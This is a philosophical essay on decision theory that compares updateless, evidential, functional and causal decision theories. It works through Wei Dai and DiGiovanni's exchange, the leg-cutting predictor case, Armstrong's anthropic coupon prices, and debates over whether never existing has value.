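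In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Wei Dai, whose 2009 post introduced updateless choice, questions DiGiovanni about when a commitment should start. Dai argues that an agent who expects her future self to be wiser, but also to act against her present preferences, should make herself updateless rather than commit to one specific act. Her future self would then work out the best policy using the agent's present probabilities. If most agents do this, agents who no longer update will make most of the choices that anyone ever makes. Dai finds it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody does it.

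DiGiovanni doesn't find it strange. Those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and nobody has bound him. He would make himself updateless with respect to the probabilities he holds at the time, so he could still use everything he had learned by then.

Dai then asks why that day should be special. Suppose someone resolves that, if he ever becomes convinced that updateless choice is correct, he will adopt it with respect to the probabilities he holds today. Once convinced, he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and that his ignorance was only a historical accident. He could then ask why he shouldn't correct the accident by acting on the probabilities he held at fifteen. Dai adds that people act on ideas, including philosophical ones, that are still unsettled, rather than running a fixed decision theory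 that could answer this for them.

DiGiovanni agrees about people and ideas but denies that there is an accident to correct. He thinks failing to commit at fifteen is a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor choosing among plans, and he isn't that predecessor. He thinks that to show he is making a mistake now, Dai would have to show that what DiGiovanni has learned since then isn't really information. He also doubts that someone can put off the change and still get its full benefit. That person's choices may correlate with those of many people who are now in the same position, but less so once they have all learned different things.

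His answer gives a consistent reason to start now. A commitment made today can still pay off by today's probabilities, whereas the agent may already know that acting on the probabilities she had at fifteen will lose her money. But it also means that two people with the same evidence and the same values will treat Omega differently if one bound herself a minute before learning about the coin and the other thought of doing so only a minute after. We accept this when people sign contracts, and DiGiovanni would presumably accept it here.

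Dai's argument also becomes less persuasive the further back it is applied. The fifteen-year-old existed, and could have made the resolution if someone had explained it to him. A created person has to imagine a predecessor who had her interests but didn't know whether she would ever exist, and DiGiovanni points out that nobody is ever in that position. He accepts that an agent might benefit from convincing herself that updateless choice is rational, if the conviction will bind her later selves. But he worries that she may also apply it to cases where no earlier self could have benefited. He also suspects that people often mistake an intention for a commitment, and give something up without getting the benefit of being bound.

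### Testing procedures instead of advising people

Someone can reject the appeal to commitment and hold, as a basic norm, that a choice should be the best one *ex ante*. DiGiovanni says he can't call such a person wrong, but he doesn't see why an agent who no longer has the earlier perspective should decide as if she did, when the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

Demski tries to give the norm more support in *Coherent Care*. He prefers to imagine designing a decision procedure and putting it into a problem to see what happens, whereas decision theorists often imagine advising someone who already has certain beliefs and options. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. The result can depend on what the procedure would choose in a given state of belief, even if nobody is ever in that state.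 For example, the leg-cutting predictor predicts what candidates would choose, including the ones it passes over.

Whoever runs the test adopts the earlier perspective, so the agent doesn't need to have existed then, and nobody needs to have made a commitment.

Demski thinks a test is fair only if the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when that procedure runs. He offers two versions of this condition. In one, the agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities given what she observes, but a predictor may still ask what she would do if she observed something that never happens. By this standard, the leg-cutting case is a fair test, and cutters do better on average. In the other version, the predictor may ask only what she would do if she believed she might be in a forecast. She then can't be certain that the predictor has created her, and her problem becomes the one in which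 she might be the model.

Demski favours the first version because it seems to allow more kinds of problem, though he can imagine deciding that the two are equally general. Someone who accepts the first version and judges procedures by their average results should agree that cutting is the better policy. But omnizoid never denied that a designer should build agents that cut, and that leaves open why the person with the saw should care what a designer would want.

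To connect the two, Demski looks at agents in nature. An animal's parts serve shared purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent is likewise a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. This counts against telling the hitchhiker to refuse to pay, since refusing in town defeats what she wanted in the desert.

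It is harder to apply to the created person, because she made no earlier decision that her present one could defeat. Her choice comes up in only one other place, the predictor's forecast, where the same procedure works from the same evidence. If the procedure takes existence as known, it favors keeping the legs in both places. Demski also allows that an agent might reasonably refuse Omega because it cares about the real world and not the one where the coin landed heads, though he says he hasn't fully worked this out.

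### Whose prior?

An *ex ante* standard requires a *prior*, the set of probabilities an agent starts from before it learns its situation. Demski considers this a disadvantage of updateless theories. CDT and EDT agents can work from their present beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs a prior, and it is unclear what that prior should contain, including which mathematical truths. The hitchhiker can use the beliefs she held in the desert, but the created person had no beliefs before being created.

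The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose there were two possible creators, only one of which ever got to work. The first creates people it expects to cut off their legs if they face the saw. The second creates people it expects to keep their legs if they face the saw, and then never shows them one. Each makes correct forecasts 99% of the time. If lives with and without legs have the same values as before, and either creator is equally likely to get to work, the policies are worth:

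cut: ½ × 39.6 + ½ × 1 = 20.3

keep: ½ × 1 + ½ × 99 = 50

She should keep her legs if she judges from a prior that leaves open which creator got to work, unless that prior makes the first creator more than about 72% likely. She should cut if the prior already takes it as given that the first creator did. So a defender of cutting has to choose a prior late enough to include the predictor's tastes but early enough to leave out its decision, and has to explain why she should set aside what she knows about the decision but not what she knows about the tastes.

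Perhaps she should use the creator's probabilities from before it looked at any blueprints, when it knew what it wanted but not which candidates would qualify. But *ex ante* value also depends on utilities. If she combines the creator's probabilities with her own utilities, she judges her choice from a position that nobody ever held. If she adopts the creator's utilities too, she is just doing what her creator wanted, which can be unattractive, as we saw in the argument about natural selection and descendants.

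Hedden's article offers another way to use the creator's opinions, replacing the rule of trusting one's own future opinions with a rule of deferring to people one regards as experts. The creator is an expert on the created person, and its forecast is good evidence of what she will do. But the creator has since learned that she exists, so if she defers to its current beliefs, she still gives her existence a probability of 1.

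Demski notes that many Bayesian agent designs already include a prior, so requiring one adds little to them, and he suggests that an agent could carry its prior along with its current beliefs. A person whose creator built her this way would have her own prior probabilities, under which her existence is uncertain, even though she had never believed them. This would settle which prior to use, but she would still need a reason to let it guide her once she knew that she existed.

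### Reasons and verdicts

Much of the dispute has relied on intuitions about particular choices. Omnizoid finds it crazy to cut off one's legs for nothing, while others find it obvious that the hitchhiker should pay. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026), DiGiovanni argues that such intuitions aren't reasons in themselves. In his view, saying that someone should do something just means that she has good enough reasons to do it, so the feeling that she should can't be a further reason. He imagines a friend who can't work out the odds of a dice game but feels strongly that he should play, and so concludes that he is likely to win. DiGiovanni thinks intuitions about cases can help us find reasons, but we then have to judge those reasons themselves.

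omnizoid and Heighn both gave reasons as well as verdicts, but the argument that cutters do better on average fares badly by this standard. DiGiovanni thinks his method arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments, because they criticise a pattern of choices across several situations without saying what is wrong with any one choice. The average over candidates has a similar weakness, since it doesn't tell the person holding the saw what makes cutting better than keeping.

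DiGiovanni's method doesn't exclude the *ex ante* norm, though, because he allows a reason to be as vague as "It seems irrational to be dynamically inconsistent". Someone else may find it just as compelling that a choice should be part of the best policy, and DiGiovanni can only report that he doesn't. Asking for reasons therefore shifts the disagreement from the legs to which reasons are compelling, but doesn't resolve it.

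FDT might supply a reason to judge the choice from an earlier time, and also give the created person a past. If she is an algorithm, she was already running in the predictor's head before the person was born. DiGiovanni objects that FDT's defenders often adopt this picture because it gives the answers they want in cases like the twin prisoner's dilemma. It seems to him that he is a human being, and he wants independent grounds for thinking otherwise. Even on this picture, though, the algorithm in the predictor's head was working out what to do after finding that it exists and has a saw in front of it. Although it ran before the person was born, it started from the same evidence as she did and never held the earlier probabilities either.

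## Caring about one instance or about all of them

Perhaps the two sides judge the choice from different times because they want different things. A commenter on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* suggests that people who argue for FDT value every copy of themselves equally, while people who argue for CDT have indexical values, meaning they care more about this instance than about others that decide alike. If so, a created person who cares only about herself makes no mistake by keeping her legs, and neither does one who cuts them off because she cares equally about everyone the predictor might have created. The commenter concludes that the debate about which choice is rational is mostly semantic.

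Wei Dai, replying under the same post, calls this a fair point and thinks it explains why many people find updateless choice counterintuitive. Dai also offers a correction, that an updateless agent need not value her copies equally. She could care twice as much about a copy in a red room as about a copy in a blue one, provided she keeps that preference whatever she observes. But she can't favour whichever copy she turns out to be, because that preference would change with the colour of the walls she sees.

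Heighn was surprised that Dai agreed, and replied that FDT doesn't value anything in itself. The agent supplies the utility function, which can be as selfish as she likes. Heighn's example is Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. A CDT agent confesses, while EDT and FDT agents stay silent. All three want to minimize their own prison time, but they disagree about how to do it.

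The commenter answered that the proposal was about cases where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, such as Bomb and the transparent boxes. But values don't fully explain those cases either. Suppose the agent looking at two full boxes will give all her winnings to a charity and doesn't care which instance of her earns them. If nobody else ever plays, taking both boxes gets the charity $1,001,000 and taking one gets it $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents with this aim take both, though they aren't selfish. An FDT agent with the same aim still leaves the $1,000. To explain this by her values, we would have to say she cares what the charity receives in a game she knows didn't happen. Someone might care about that, especially if she believes every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, but it is a stranger concern than caring about one's copies.

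Dai has another reason for thinking the dispute is more than semantic. People do seem to have indexical values, but Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists as an open problem that such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who had them would want to change them. Suppose a machine will copy someone tonight, and tomorrow each copy can take $1 at a cost of $3 to the other. Tonight she wants both copies to do well, but tomorrow each will care only about its own money, so both will take the dollar and end up $2 poorer. If she could rewrite her values tonight, she would make each copy care about both. An updateless theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents don't have indexical values, so it doesn't help someone who does. But a created person who expects no copies, and has always known which instance she is, has no similar reason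 to change her values.

### A coupon for one copy or two

Values have a clearer effect when the copies' choices don't affect whether they exist. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers a fair coin toss that produces one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails. Each copy is in an identical room and can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong works out the most a copy should pay using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the fact that identical copies decide alike, and what the copies care about. He does this without first asking how confident a copy should be that the coin landed tails.

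If the copies care about their total winnings, buying at a price of £*x* is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so they should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If they care about their average winnings, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*

and they should pay up to 1/2.

These prices match the probabilities of tails that SIA and the minimal reference class give. Someone who saw a copy pay 60 pence couldn't tell whether the copy was a selfish CDT agent who accepts SIA or an EDT agent who gives tails a probability of 1/2 and adds up both copies' winnings. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool here. Being well calibrated could mean matching how often tails is right per guess or per coin toss. If the experiment runs 1,000 times, copies who always guess tails are right in about 1,000 of 1,500 guesses, but on only about 500 of 1,000 tosses.

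Even the reference class has a counterpart among the copies' values. Suppose they want to raise the average for a group that also includes nine cleaners, whose winnings are zero either way. The group has 10 members on heads and 11 on tails, so buying is worth

½ × (−*x*)/10 + ½ × 2(1 − *x*)/11

This is positive when *x* is below 20/31, or about 65 pence. Wide SSA gives tails a probability of exactly 20/31 if its reference class includes the nine cleaners. As the number of cleaners grows, the limit on *x* approaches 2/3 of a pound. It is hard to see what could determine whether the cleaners belong in SSA's reference class, but whether the copies care about the cleaners is at least a fact about the copies.

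Armstrong explains the presumptuous philosopher in the same way. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion trillion such philosophers and the smaller one contains one. A philosopher who cares about their total winnings should bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, because if he wins there, all of them win, and he needn't claim to know which theory is true to make that bet.

An agent who cares about averages can also act as if she accepted the Doomsday argument, which uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, since otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and survival would mean ten times as many people. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. An agent who wants a high average over everyone who ever lives values the unrelated coupon five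 and a half times as much, because it can also pay out if humanity dies out, when there are fewer people to average over. She therefore bets as if she expected extinction, even though she still gives survival a 50% chance.

The selfish case is harder because "selfish" can mean more than one thing. Armstrong calls the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, with equal chances for each. A selfish Sleeping Beauty gives no weight to Snow White's winnings on tails. But if only Snow White exists, it is unclear whether she counts as a stranger or as the person Sleeping Beauty would have been.

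| World | Probability | Snow White is a stranger | Snow White counts as her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price worth paying | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Armstrong calls the first kind of agent physically selfish, because she identifies herself by physical continuity, and calls the second psychologically selfish. He thinks the difficulty shows that selfishness isn't a stable concept. He also says a selfish presumptuous philosopher should bet at even odds, which is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish.

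Armstrong's results for selfish copies rely on treating their decisions as linked, and an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) may object to that. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all want everyone to treat their decisions as linked. A CDT agent can want that too and still see no reason to do so herself.

Creation cases depend more on a different principle of Armstrong's, that the way a problem came about makes no difference if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. He needs it because he gets the prices for the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem by asking what she would commit to on Sunday, and newly created copies had no earlier time at which to commit. To support the principle, he imagines giving Beauty a drug that erases her memories of her past, then offering to sell them back to her while she decides. She seems to have no reason to buy them.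 DiGiovanni could agree about the memories and still deny that the two problems are the same, because someone who bound herself on Sunday no longer has the choice that a created copy has. Armstrong's theory therefore doesn't give omnizoid an independent reason to judge choices *ex ante*.

The difference between totals and averages also matters in the leg-cutting case. Suppose the candidates all run the same decision function. Cutting then gives the higher total value, but keeping gives the higher average among people who exist, as in the earlier count of 1,000 candidates. Impartial concern for one's type is therefore not enough to justify cutting, because an FDT agent who values all instances equally and doesn't update will still keep her legs if she cares about that average.

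### What is it worth never to have existed?

In the coupon case, the table gives a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty 0 in the world without her. Any other number would lead to the same price, because buying the coupon doesn't make that world more or less likely. In the leg-cutting case, her policy affects whether she exists, so the number matters. If never existing is worth *v*, cutting is the better policy *ex ante* when

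0.99 × 40 + 0.01*v* > 0.01 × 100 + 0.99*v*

or when *v* is below about 39.4. Heighn stipulates in Procreation* that the agent prefers a miserable life to no life at all. But some philosophers deny that never existing can be better or worse for someone than living.

Comparativism is the view that existing can be better for a person than never existing. Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert discuss it in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022). On the full version of the view, existing is better for a person if her well-being is positive, and just as good as never existing if it is zero. Full anti-comparativists hold that two outcomes are comparable for a person only if she exists in both. The philosopher John Broome argues that if living were better for someone than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her, but in that case she would not have existed for it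 to be worse for her.

Greaves and Cusbert reply, in a version of their essay in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), that this argument also rules out comparisons both sides accept. They imagine Connie, who doesn't exist but would have a well-being of 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Both sides agree that the world with 20 is better for her. But suppose that in a world where someone doesn't exist, it can't be true that anything is better for her, and that such comparisons have the same truth value in every world. Then no world is better than another for anyone who might not have existed, which is absurd.

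Greaves and Cusbert suggest that such comparisons are about ways things could go for a person. If a father tells his daughter that beans are good for her, he can be right even if she never eats any, because he means that her health would improve if she did. One way things could go for a person is that she is never born, which they call having a null life. They don't claim to have settled whether a null life is better or worse than other lives, which is a question about value. They argue only that metaphysics doesn't rule out comparativism.

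In *Better to be than not to be?* (2012), Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss Broome's worry and defend a more cautious view. Someone who exists can say that existing is better for her than not existing, but it doesn't follow that things would have been worse for her if she had never existed. This view helps a created person who wants to put a number on never existing, because she exists when she makes the calculation. It doesn't imply that the candidates the predictor passed over are worse off. According to Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, Ingmar Persson goes further and thinks that never existing is worse than a good life even for people who never exist, so on his view the rejected candidates do lose out.

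If comparativism is false, the *ex ante* calculation has gaps in it:

cut: 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × ?

keep: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × ?

We can't fix this by comparing the policies only in cases where she exists under both, because there aren't any. When the predictor is right, she exists only if she would cut, and when it is wrong, she exists only if she would keep her legs. So neither policy is better for her *ex ante*. This assumes that one outcome can be better for her than another only if she exists in both, and Pummer notes in *The Worseness of Nonexistence* that many people find it incoherent to deny this. Once she exists, though, she compares 100 with 40, and both values are defined, so omnizoid's verdict doesn't depend on which view of non-existence is correct.

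*Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, by Nebel, tries to make sense of an asymmetric view, on which a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life isn't better for her than never existing. If the cutter's life without legs is still happy, then being created doesn't benefit her, so it can't make up for the loss of her legs. If her life is miserable, the predictor harms her by creating her, which also counts against cutting.

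A defender of cutting can respond that utilities measure what an agent wants, which needn't be what is good for her. People make wills because they want certain things to happen after they die. An agent might likewise prefer a world in which she lives without legs to one in which she never exists, even if neither is better *for her*. That preference is enough for an FDT agent to calculate that she should cut. But the defender can then no longer say that the cutter has already benefited in return for her legs. The cutter is then more like someone who pays Omega after losing the coin toss.

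### Changing what an agent wants

If values can affect behaviour this much, perhaps we can get the benefits of FDT by keeping CDT and changing the agent's values. Schwarz suggests this in response to the argument that evolution should have favoured people who cooperate with their twins and refuse to pay blackmailers. If Donald, a blackmail victim, is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than pay, refusing is the rational choice under CDT. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, Schwarz says staying silent becomes the dominant option.

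This is only just true with Schwarz's figures. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two. But if the clone confesses, the total is ten years whatever Twinky does. If she cares even slightly less about her clone than about herself, she does better by confessing when she expects her clone to confess, so two such CDT agents can both confess. The dollar version in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper avoids this problem. Cooperating there raises the total whatever the twin does, so an agent who cares equally about both always does better by cooperating.

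Heighn wrote *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* and objected in the discussion below it that changing the utility function ignores the original problem. If a program plays chess badly, we should improve the program rather than redefine what counts as a winning position. An FDT agent stays silent whether or not she cares about her clone.

Heighn is right that a selfish prisoner still needs to know what to do, and telling her that she would be better off if she cared more about others doesn't answer that. But Schwarz was also explaining how evolution, or an engineer, could produce successful agents without FDT, and changing the agents' values is a perfectly good way to do that. He would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. He admits that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise in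 worlds like ours. He also accepts that purely selfish agents in our world might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT.

A designer could help a candidate pass the leg-cutting predictor's test in the same way, by making her so grateful for her existence that she values the act of cutting at more than 60. She would then cut even if she followed CDT, because the satisfaction of showing her gratitude would outweigh the loss of her legs. But this gives a person who lacks that desire no reason to cut. If she acquired it after she was created, she would be willing to lose her legs, but her new desire wouldn't cause the predictor to create her.

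### When everyone wants the same thing

We can see which disagreements remain by giving the same values to agents who follow different theories. The table assumes that 1,000 exact copies play the transparent-box game or are candidates in the leg-cutting case, so an impartial agent has others to care about. It also assumes that never existing is worth 0. For an FDT agent, "her own" has to refer to a particular copy fixed in advance, because of Dai's point about indexical values.

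| Case | What she wants | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinky and her clone | a short sentence for herself | confess | stay silent | stay silent |
| Twinky and her clone | a low total sentence | stay silent, if her clone might | stay silent | stay silent |
| Transparent boxes, both full | high winnings of her own | both boxes | both boxes | box B only |
| Transparent boxes, both full | high total winnings | both boxes | box B only | box B only |
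| Leg-cutting | a good life for herself | keep | keep | cut |
| Leg-cutting | a high total value of lives | keep | cut | cut |

Changing what an EDT agent wants changes her choice in the last two cases. With the transparent boxes, the copies together win about $990 million if they all leave the $1,000 when they see it, and about $11 million if they all take both boxes. The commenter's proposal therefore works for an EDT agent who cares about the total. She leaves the $1,000 because doing so is evidence that the others do too, and she doesn't have to ignore the million she can see.

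It doesn't work for a CDT agent with the same impartial values, because her choice has no effect on the other copies' boxes or on how many of them exist. Heighn's claim that the created person's procedure also decides in the predictor's head is about what depends on her choice, so a CDT agent can reject it however much she cares about other copies.

EDT and FDT agents also disagree when the predictor considers only one candidate. Once the candidate exists, there are no other copies for an impartial EDT agent to care about, so she keeps her legs. An FDT agent with the same values cuts them off, because she gives weight to the possibility that the predictor never created her.
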